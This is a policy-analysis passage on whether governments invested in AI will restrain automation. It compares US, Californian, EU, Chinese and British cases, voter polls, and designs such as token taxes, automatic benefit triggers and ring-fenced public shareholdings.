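A year after Trump defended the dockworkers, his administration set out to stop American states from regulating AI too heavily. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of 11 December 2025, presents American leadership in AI as a source of security and of "dominance across many domains". A president can't repeal a state's law by order. Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* explains that the administration instead identifies state AI laws it considers onerous, challenges them in court, withholds some federal funds from the states concerned and seeks a federal law to override them.

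Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists what the order would leave to the states: child protection, regulation of data centre infrastructure, and how state agencies buy and use AI. The list doesn't include worker protection, though the administration can add topics later. California could therefore limit how its own offices replace clerks with software, but a similar rule for private employers would be open to challenge unless the administration added an exception.

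Trump's two positions conflict less than they seem to. Port automation would have benefited foreign shipping companies and hurt a union that could stop trade. AI benefits American companies, and the administration relies on their growth for investment and to stay ahead of China. The office workers AI may displace have no comparable union. The order also doesn't mention job losses. It removes protections that states might have adopted later, and most of the people who would have needed them don't know it yet.

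The Democrats' victory in November 2026 did not cancel the order. *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (Jones Walker, 2026) notes that the administration keeps the instruments it created without Congress, including a Justice Department task force that sues states over their AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. But the White House had also asked Congress for a federal law to displace much of the states' regulation, and the new majority can refuse to pass it.

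### Bills in Congress before and after the elections

Members of Congress introduced a series of bills for displaced workers in the months before the elections, almost all of them about compensation:

| Sponsor and date | Proposal | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, July 2026 | A fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff | Revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres |
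| Representative Greg Casar, August 2026 | Jobs in house-building, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment | A tax on AI tokens |
| Senator Mark Kelly, September 2026 | A federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities | Companies that benefit most from AI |
| Senator Ron Wyden, October 2026 | National minimum standards for unemployment benefits, with wider coverage and longer payments in a downturn | Not tied to AI companies in the published summaries |

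Rep. Greg Casar's bill to tax AI tokens comes closest to an automation tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents it as protection against mass unemployment, and Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) explains what the revenue would pay for. As with any token charge, people who use AI as an assistant would pay too. Sen. Mark Kelly's bill, described in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), is meant to make the companies that gain most invest in workers. Like Casar's and Warner's proposals, it would raise more money for the safety net as the industry grew.

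Wyden's bill is the simplest promise to check. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, up from the usual maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The national rate last reached that level in 2020, during the pandemic. Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI could displace 9% of workers over a decade amounts to less than 1% a year, and many of those people would find other work, so the forecast could come true without the full 52 weeks ever becoming available. But the extension would be automatic, so it wouldn't depend on a later government's willingness to act or on proof that AI was to blame.

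These bills are weak evidence of how a government with a stake in automation behaves, because their sponsors were in the minority and could promise whatever they liked. The same people will control both houses from January 2027. Several have put the subject on their agenda, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The measure in that survey most likely to win support from both parties is a commission, proposed by Warner and the Republican senator Mike Rounds, to identify what Congress could do for workers.

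Some Democrats do want to slow AI. In September 2026 Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and to ban the release of "superintelligence". The criteria that Crowell & Moring list for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured computers and to keep running after someone tries to shut it down. None of these concerns jobs, so a program that could replace every bookkeeper in the country but do none of those things might fall outside the ban. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders did warn of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", but Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that his greatest concern was the future of the human race.

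### The cases compared

| Case | What the government stood to gain | What workers stood to lose | What it did | Did the measure last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's tax credit, 2017 | Factory investment and exports | Factory jobs | Made automated equipment slightly more expensive | It partly reversed the cut within three years |
| American ports, 2024 | Little, since shipping lines are mostly foreign | Dock jobs | Trump backed the union | The union's contract runs until 2030 |
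| California's driverless trucks, 2023–24 | Technology investment and the taxes on it | Drivers' jobs | Newsom vetoed a compulsory human operator twice | There was no restraint to keep |
| California's dismissal rules, 2025–26 | Cheaper management for employers | A human decision before dismissal | Newsom vetoed a broad bill, then the legislature passed a narrower one | Too recent to tell |
| EU rules for software at work, 2024 | Faster adoption of AI | Fair treatment by software | Adopted duties for developers and employers | It postponed them to December 2027 |
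| British AI policy, 2025 | Growth | Jobs that AI can do | Promoted adoption and raised payroll tax | There was no restraint to keep |
| Chinese rulings and guidelines, 2024–26 | Growth and leadership in AI | Jobs and severance pay | Penalised dismissals and urged caution | The published rulings agree, but the guidelines date from October 2026 |
| American order against state laws, 2025 | AI investment and a lead over China | Protections that states might adopt | Challenged state AI laws | It survived the elections |

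Apart from China, governments restrained automation only slightly or only where they had little to gain from it. That fits the sceptical argument, but these are eight prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and in several of them workers' bargaining power could also explain the outcome. Trump, for example, had little to gain from automated ports, but he also faced a union that was about to strike.

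Port workers and truck drivers make a better comparison, since both had strong unions and do work that nobody can move abroad. Politicians supported the port workers but not the truck drivers. Professional lobbying can't explain the difference. Rivalry between countries doesn't either, because it should have left California free to restrain a local service. Rivalry between American states may explain it better, since a company that develops driverless trucks can move from New Jersey to Texas and a port can't. Different politicians made the two decisions, though, and Newsom may have trusted his vehicle regulators.

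The dismissal rules are further evidence that governments accept procedural requirements more readily than limits on automation itself. Having a person approve each dismissal takes an employer a few minutes, while keeping a person in each truck means paying a full salary. The government also stands to lose more from the truck rule, which may be why Newsom objected to the breadth of SB 7, while his business office objected to the truck bill over the prospect of companies leaving.

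### Why governments restrain chip sales more readily than job losses

Governments with a stake in AI do restrain it when they see a threat to national security. The clearest American example is the licensing of advanced chip sales to China. The Treasury has a direct interest in these sales because it takes a share of them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

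The department tightened its rules in November 2026, amid a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. It addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and it blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including a large Nvidia customer that investigators had suspected of smuggling. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

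This episode shows that a government with a financial stake can act against its own revenue, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The administration had loosened the rules when the company lobbied for looser ones, and tightened them only after a public embarrassment. The income at risk was also small compared with the federal budget, and most of it had not yet been received.

Controlling chips is also easier for a government than slowing automation. Competition with China gives the United States a reason to withhold chips, since doing so may help it stay ahead, but also a reason not to slow automation at home. Chips come from a few companies and cross borders, so officials can count them and license their export under laws Congress passed long ago for other sensitive goods. Automation happens in millions of offices, often through software that firms already had, and no American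 official has the power to license it.

The harm is different too. If advanced chips help a rival's army, the state is in danger and the officials who approved the sale may be held responsible, but nobody is held responsible when a company leaves junior posts unfilled. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend an AI model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. A gradual loss of work would hardly meet that test, because no single model causes it and it doesn't become an emergency at any particular time.

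## Surveys of voters and officials

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most want the government to protect workers. A government that profits from automation might still restrain it if it would otherwise lose the next election. But in 2026 few Americans chose a candidate because of AI, and the public preferred retraining to taxes. Nearly all these surveys are American, so they are a poor guide to countries such as China, where voters can't remove the government.

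### Fear for the country's jobs and for one's own

In June 2026, 71% of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 5% thought it would lead to more, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In 2024, 64% of the public had expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the AI experts Pew surveyed that year. Other pollsters get similar results with different wording. In a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026, 70% thought advances in AI were likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). In a Bentley–Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce jobs over the next decade (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

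This fear has grown while measured job losses have stayed small. That timing is useful because restraint prevents the most harm if firms expect it before they automate. But people who only expect job losses may be less determined than people who have suffered them.

Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026), which includes British, American, Danish and Indian samples, asked respondents how likely AI or automation was to replace their jobs within ten years. Forty percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. British and American workers thought AI was worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and especially Indian workers thought the opposite.

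In Roy and Saha's model, the deciding voter wants a limit on automation only if she stands to lose from it. If most workers feel safe, self-interest alone won't produce a majority for restraint. But people also vote out of concern for others, and the office workers who feel most threatened have more political influence than most. Younger people may have less influence because they vote at lower rates. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. The decline in the payroll data is also in this age group.

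### Slowing AI, taxing it and retraining workers

In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be an extremely or very important government priority, compared with about half for promoting innovation (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

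Most people also rated economic growth as highly important, but the question didn't make them choose, so their answers don't show how much growth they would give up for other priorities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, and that more of them wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A government that didn't want to slow down could truthfully cite public support for outpacing China.

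Wanting to slow AI is also different from wanting to slow automation. Many people fear that AI will escape human control or help criminals, and a government could address those fears with safety tests that saved no jobs. Polls about taxing firms that replace workers are more relevant, but advocacy groups commission many of them. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* describes a survey of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, which campaigns on their behalf. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 84% supported free training for displaced workers. The least popular idea in the poll, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI to fund unemployment support, had 69% support.

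The description of that tax mentions what workers would gain but not the higher prices or lost investment that might follow. Support often falls once people hear about such costs. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) allows for this by giving respondents short arguments for and against each policy before they choose a side. CSAIP, an American group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 ideas this way, and 61 still had more supporters than opponents. The top dozen all led by at least 40 points, which means at least 70% were in favour, since nobody could answer "undecided". Policies on training and the labour market did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership.

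A majority supported 31 of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and, if CSAIP counted in the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 that didn't. The two groups contain different kinds of policy, so the word "AI" may not explain the difference. Still, a general improvement such as Senator Wyden's longer unemployment benefits may be easier to pass than a measure aimed at AI companies. CSAIP's opposing arguments were only a sentence long, and a real tax would face a much bigger campaign. Leading the Future, a political network with backers in Silicon Valley, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025.

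Voters and an invested government therefore disagree less than sceptics assume. Both accept compensation more readily than an automation tax. Voters press a government to pay for retraining, but probably press it much less to make software more expensive.

### Wanting action from a government that people distrust

*AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports a February survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found in January that 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether government policy would make sure that AI was used appropriately. Two-thirds answered "probably not" or "certainly not".

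The pollsters didn't ask whether the government profits from AI, although these answers sound like the sceptical argument. Respondents might distrust the government because they think officials don't understand the technology, or because they dislike the president. Party loyalty clearly matters, since 57% of Trump's most committed supporters told Fox News they were confident. But it can't be the whole explanation, because overall confidence has hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

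Distrust of both parties weakens the electoral threat. In the September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters angry about automation can punish the government only by voting for someone else, and they have little reason to do that if they expect the same from the opposition. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, whom Garekar quotes, sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach.

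### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to AI did win votes in November 2026, but mostly in contests over data centres and related development. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 41 such local ballot contests, of which the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them.

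Polls give different estimates of how much AI affected voters' choice of candidates, depending on the question. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, which put it last among the options. But Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Both results can be true because a voter can name many major factors but only one main reason. In a CBS News (2026) exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first.

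Job losses were also not the main complaint about data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI, which might include fear for jobs. After adjusting for party loyalty, the survey's organisers found that opponents of data centres were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. The organisers suggest the issue helped the Democrats, but some people may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

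Voters also lose very little by rejecting a data centre. Their town may miss out on some tax revenue, but they can still use AI that runs elsewhere. An automation tax, by contrast, would make services more expensive for the people who voted for it. The ballot results are therefore strong evidence that voters will block a local nuisance, but weak evidence that they would pay to protect other people's jobs.

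An invested government can respond to voters, as happened in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he said Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was "in name only". An outside group could check this promise by looking for permits, but it couldn't check a promise about hiring that way.

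### Experiments that tell people about automation

Unlike polls, survey experiments can show whether learning about automation changes what people want, because researchers give information to a random part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's. *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, reports three such experiments with American workers. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

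Later results are mixed, and *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers, summarises several. Golin and Rauh (2022) found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on people's plans to retrain. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers underestimated how much of their work machines could do, and changed their training plans when they learned more. Jeffrey (2021) found that policy preferences depended on how researchers framed automation. If that is right, the arguments politicians and companies use may matter as much as the facts about displacement.

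These experiments predate most of the public argument about generative AI. A similar experiment today might find a smaller effect because seven in ten Americans already expect job losses. Reading a paragraph about automation is also very different from losing a salary, so a weak response to information doesn't rule out a strong response to mass lay-offs.

Even a strong response from voters might not lead a government to restrain automation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites research finding that vulnerability to industrial robots increased support for the radical right. A government invested in automation could offer those voters tighter immigration rules or higher tariffs and keep the gains.

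### What local officials think

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. A majority supported government oversight of AI and policies to deal with unemployment it might cause. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt they did not know enough to make decisions about AI.

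This counts somewhat against the idea that people in government are indifferent to displaced workers. But American local governments depend heavily on property taxes, and they don't tax the worldwide profits of AI companies or pay for unemployment benefits, so their officials can favour regulation that other governments would have to pay for. The survey also took place before disputes over data centres made AI a local budget issue.

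Hatz and colleagues asked about particular measures, including a robot tax. An official's support for such a tax doesn't show how much growth she would give up for it, and surveys that ask officials to make that choice are hard to find. Researchers could ask each official to choose between two plans for her city, one that raised revenue by 4% and eliminated 500 clerical jobs, and another that raised it by 1% and kept them. If they varied the numbers at random, they could estimate how much revenue officials would give up to keep each job. If the sceptical argument is right, officials would give up less in cities whose budgets depend more on the technology industry.

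## Institutional designs meant to make restraint credible

When a government has a financial stake in automation, voters push it harder to retrain people than to slow automation, so its promise of restraint needs some other support. The government could hand the decision to an independent regulator or tie it to a statistic. It could also keep its shares away from the ministers who write the rules, give workers ways to enforce the promise, or legislate while it still has little to lose from restraint. Almost nobody has tried these designs on automation, so most of the evidence comes from central banks, unemployment benefits and oil money.

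### An independent regulator

Independent central banks are the standard remedy for time inconsistency. Before an election, a government has a reason to cut interest rates, because hiring picks up quickly and prices rise later. Firms and unions that expect this raise prices and wage demands in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates but kept the right to set the inflation target, which is now 2%. Ministers may still want a boom before an election, but they can't order the Bank to cut rates to create one.

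In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Another economist, Adam Posen, doubted that independence was the cause, arguing that banks and other lenders, who lose from inflation, press for both independence and low inflation. If he is right, an independent agency lasts only where a powerful group defends it. Dockworkers might defend an automation regulator, but graduates who have not yet been hired would struggle to do so.

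An independent regulator could set the rate of an automation tax much as a central bank sets interest rates. It might aim for displaced workers to recover a certain share of their lost wages within two years, and raise the tax whenever they recovered less. But it would have to wait two years for each result, whereas central banks get inflation figures every month, and the measure would leave out people who had never had a job. Parliaments also rarely let unelected officials set taxes.

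Britain has recently tested how independent regulators can remain when ministers want growth. Since 2017 the law has required many regulators to consider the desirability of economic growth, and in 2024 the government extended this duty to the regulators of communications, energy and water. The duty doesn't override their other duties, but it would in effect give an agency meant to slow automation a dual mandate. US Senator Brian Schatz has planned roughly the reverse. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), regulators would have to prioritize employment once unemployment had exceeded 5.5% for two quarters.

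In January 2025 British ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, a little over two years after he took the post. Nobody accused him of misconduct. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said he had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. His interim successor, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The authority kept enforcing the law, and in October 2025 it formally designated Google and Apple as dominant in search or mobile software, which gave it new powers over them. But outsiders can't see which investigations its staff decided not to open.

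Ministers can't dismiss a governor of the Bank of England for disagreeing with them about interest rates. An automation regulator would need the same protection, and that protection would have to withstand a determined leader. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80% the following year.

### Taxes and benefits that start automatically

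Under an automatic rule, a government that wants to break its promise has to stop something the law has already set in motion, and the people who lose by it will notice. Without such a rule, ministers can break the promise simply by failing to act.

American unemployment benefits have worked partly this way since 1970. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, and a state whose unemployment crosses a threshold pays for another 13 or, in some cases, 20. Under the compulsory test, people drawing benefits must make up at least 5% of the workers the system covers, and that rate must be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can add a test based on everyone looking for work, which requires an unemployment rate of at least 6.5% that is also at least 10% higher than in one of the two previous years.

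These tests suit recessions better than lasting job loss. If unemployment rises to 9% and stays there, it is soon no higher than in earlier years, and the extra weeks of benefits stop. This threatened to happen after the 2008 recession, so Congress temporarily let states compare their rates with a third earlier year. The compulsory test also doesn't count graduates who have never worked, since they don't qualify for benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* makes the broader point that the system was designed for temporary job loss.

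A Senate bill, S. 2312, would replace the optional test with a three-month average of 5.5%, according to the text on congress.wiki. Under the official version on GovInfo, the federal government would also pay the full cost of the extra weeks. States now normally pay half, which gives them a reason to avoid the optional test.

The choice of threshold matters a lot. Suppose the whole country counts as one state, and unemployment starts at 4.3% in January and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month.

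| Trigger | Month in which unemployment reaches it | Unemployment by then |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2312: three-month average of 5.5% | August | 5.7% |
| Schatz's plan: average above 5.5% in two successive quarters | December | 6.5% |
| Wyden's bill: 8.5% | October of the following year | 8.5% |

In a workforce of 170 million, about 3.7 million more people would be unemployed by the time Schatz's plan took effect. Firms would already have automated those jobs, so a tax that started then could only slow further displacement.

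Representative Casar's token tax avoids part of this delay by starting at a low rate and rising with unemployment. Osmonbekov reports that companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher, while unemployment is 5% or less. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the double test would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the unemployment measure includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs. The measure might therefore count some of the graduates whom ordinary benefits miss.

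Suppose such a tax takes 3% of AI companies' revenue when unemployment is 5%, and the rate rises by 2 points for each additional point of unemployment. At 7% unemployment, the rate is 7%. If the companies have taxable sales of $200 billion a year, the government collects $14 billion. At $70,000 per job, including health insurance, that pays for 200,000 public jobs. But the rise from 5% to 7% has left 3.4 million more people unemployed, and hiring all of them would cost $238 billion, more than the companies' total taxable sales.

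The tax would also do little to slow automation. If the supplier passed on the whole 7% tax, software that replaces a worker earning 60,000 would cost 21,400 instead of 20,000, and the employer would still save 38,600. The rate would have to reach 200% to remove the saving.

An invested government could suspend even this tax. PolicyRisk says the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in extraordinary national emergencies, and a government could call mass unemployment an emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over trade deficits, which the United States had run for decades. Congress could also pass a law changing the rate or the threshold, or the government could interfere with the unemployment statistic. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, so an automatic tax would also require protecting the people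 who count the unemployed.

Automatic payments have lasted better than automatic cuts. American public pensions have risen with prices under a standing formula since 1975, which benefits tens of millions of voters. Another formula was supposed to hold down the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays to doctors. It hurt an organised profession, and Congress overrode the cuts every year from 2003 and repealed the formula in 2015. An automatic benefit for displaced workers would resemble the pension formula, while an automatic tax on AI companies would resemble the fee formula.

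A rule based on the wage share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would be even slower to take effect. Statisticians revise the figure and disagree about how to treat the self-employed and wear on equipment. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that labour's share of net income, which leaves out that wear, is still near its historical average. Harm to a small group, such as the young workers in the payroll data, also may not show up in either unemployment or the wage share.

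### Keeping public shares away from ministers

Norway is the best-known example of ring-fencing. It saves its oil income in a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The central bank manages the fund and invests only abroad, and the government can normally spend about 3% of the fund's value a year. This limit matters as much as the fund's separation from ministers. Suppose the American government put an $800 billion stake in AI companies into a fund with the same limit, and the shares fell by 20%. The fund would lose $160 billion, but the amount the government could spend each year would fall by only $4.8 billion. A minister who cared mainly about the next budget would have much less reason to protect the share price.

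Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a similar separation for public stakes in AI companies. An independent fund would hold the shares, outside the control of any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The law would cap or suspend the fund's votes, and any directors the fund appointed would have a narrow financial task. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in public contracts and no automatic bailout. Kalash worries that companies would otherwise give up a few percent of their shares in exchange for political leniency, since this could cost them less than strict regulation.

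These rules are better at stopping ministers from using the company for political ends than at stopping its share price from influencing ministers. Limits on voting prevent the political use, but a share without a vote falls just as far when the government announces a tax on automation. Firewalls can keep the fund's managers from lobbying the regulator, but the finance minister will still know roughly what the government owns.

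A passive fund still gives ministers a reason to protect share prices, though a weaker one than a direct shareholding does. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of the country's sovereign wealth fund while a committee reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. The dispute was about war and human rights, and the politicians wanted to keep a broad portfolio rather than shield particular companies. But the episode shows that a large holding can affect politics even when a central bank manages it.

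Norwegian ministers also write few of the rules for the companies in their fund, because those companies are foreign, an advantage that an American fund would lack. At home, the state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and takes 78% of oil profits in tax, and it still offers new exploration licences. Saving oil revenue has made Norway's budget less sensitive to the oil price, but it hasn't removed the government's interest in producing oil.

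A larger public stake would make the conflict worse. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the public half of the leading AI companies. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the tax would apply to those with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders also wants to pause advanced AI. A government that owned half of these companies would lose ten times as much from a pause as one that owned 5%. However, an owner with half the votes could order the companies to slow down, which a fund of the kind Kalash proposes could not do.

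### Enforcement by courts, workers and local governments

Courts, unions and local governments can enforce restraint even if ministers' incentives stay the same. A court can hold a government to a promise if the law states it precisely enough. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country narrowly met this target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. Automation has no comparable target, so a judge would have nothing to measure a government against unless parliament first wrote one into law.

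Unions can negotiate contracts that limit automation and that ministers can't repeal on their own. American dockworkers have done this, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on how studios use AI after a long strike in 2023. But Brookings notes that just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. A union also loses its leverage once software can do its members' work during a strike, so its best chance to bargain over automation is before then.

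The Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank close to the labour movement, argues that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers through easier union organising, better social insurance and low unemployment. *Solidarity Insurance* proposes paying unemployment benefits to strikers, and to people who quit because AI has made their jobs much worse. These payments would support workers' bargaining power as well as their income, but they would still depend partly on the government keeping its promise to fund them.

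German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, give some workers rights they can enforce without striking. An employer planning a major change must negotiate with the council. The council can't forbid the change, but it can usually obtain a compensation plan for affected workers, through arbitration if necessary. It can also block software that monitors staff until the two sides agree on its use. In 2021 the economist Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that industrial robots did not make Germans already working in manufacturing more likely to be displaced. Many moved to other tasks at the same firm, while manufacturers hired fewer young people. Works councils may have helped protect the existing workers, although the study didn't isolate their effect.

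Lower levels of government can restrain automation when they bear its costs but receive little of its profits. Among the American examples Brookings lists, Illinois in 2025 banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying those companies subsidies. The laws that have passed mainly protect licensed or organised professions, as Ball expected. States also worry about losing companies to their neighbours, and the federal government can challenge their laws in court, as the Trump administration has set out to do.

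### Legislating before there is much to lose

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments should tax AI before they come to depend on it. Like Drago and Laine, they fear that a state living on AI revenue would neglect its citizens as some oil states do, so they want parliaments to pass the tax while the state still needs people's work.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which is a percentage of what a customer pays to use an AI model. At a 10% rate, the AI company would owe the government $0.10 for every $1 of tokens a customer buys. The cloud company whose computers run the model would count the tokens so that the tax office could check the AI company's reports. If the count was unreliable, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede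 that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. A company could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers.

The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever the developer is based. Portugal could then recover a small part of the income tax it lost when American software replaced a bookkeeper. A 10% tax on software costing 20,000 would bring in 2,000, compared with the 18,000 lost in income tax. Portugal's government would also gain a small financial interest in higher sales of the software.

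Even this example assumes that businesses pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt businesses and charge only final consumers. Yet they also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage firms get from choosing machines over people. The exemption leaves that advantage in place, so their tax would hardly affect the pace of automation, though it would protect public revenue, which could then support workers' incomes.

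Early legislation also has a timing problem. Irwin and colleagues suggest charging the tax only once AI profits become very large, to avoid discouraging innovation. A parliament would pass the law while it had little to lose, but companies would start paying when they were rich enough to fight it and the government had more reason to agree with them. Still, repealing a law is harder than blocking a new one. Germany wrote a limit on public borrowing into its constitution in 2009, so parliament needed a two-thirds majority in March 2025 to exempt most defence spending and create a €500 billion infrastructure fund. Supporters of the changes reached that threshold, but a smaller majority could not have passed them.

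Other countries can also undermine an early tax. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and their governments could retaliate against a smaller country that taxed them. Irwin and colleagues cite earlier taxes on digital services, which led the United States to threaten tariffs. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

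Irwin and colleagues recommend that willing countries act together, and they note that the European Union adopted its privacy law and the AI Act despite American opposition. The EU's large market makes it harder to threaten than Canada. But the EU has already postponed much of the AI Act, and a token tax would be harder to agree on because EU tax laws generally need every member state's consent. The United States could therefore block an EU-wide tax by persuading a single government, although a smaller group of members could still go ahead.

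### What each design can protect

| Design | Pace of automation | Income | Bargaining power | An invested government's easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Yes, if it can set a tax or refuse permission | Only indirectly | No | Replace its head or give it a duty to promote growth |
| Automatic tax or benefit | Little at the tax rates in Casar's bill | Yes | Slightly, since longer benefits let people refuse bad offers | Declare an emergency or change the threshold |
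| Ring-fenced shareholding | No, though it weakens one reason to oppose restraint | Yes, if the law reserves the returns for workers | No | Spend more of the fund |
| Courts, unions, works councils and local governments | Yes, where workers have a contract or a veto | Yes, through compensation plans | Yes | Override local laws or weaken labour law |
| Early token tax | Only at a high rate that businesses also pay | Yes, if the money goes to workers | No | Delay the start or give way to foreign pressure |

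Income is the easiest of the three to protect. Bargaining power is the hardest, because protecting it requires a government to give up some of its own power. The designs can support each other. An automatic tax would be more reliable if an independent agency measured unemployment, and unions could complain if the tax failed to start. Young people who never get hired would still be the least protected, because they would depend mainly on public jobs or benefits that don't require a work record.

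### The case against binding governments early

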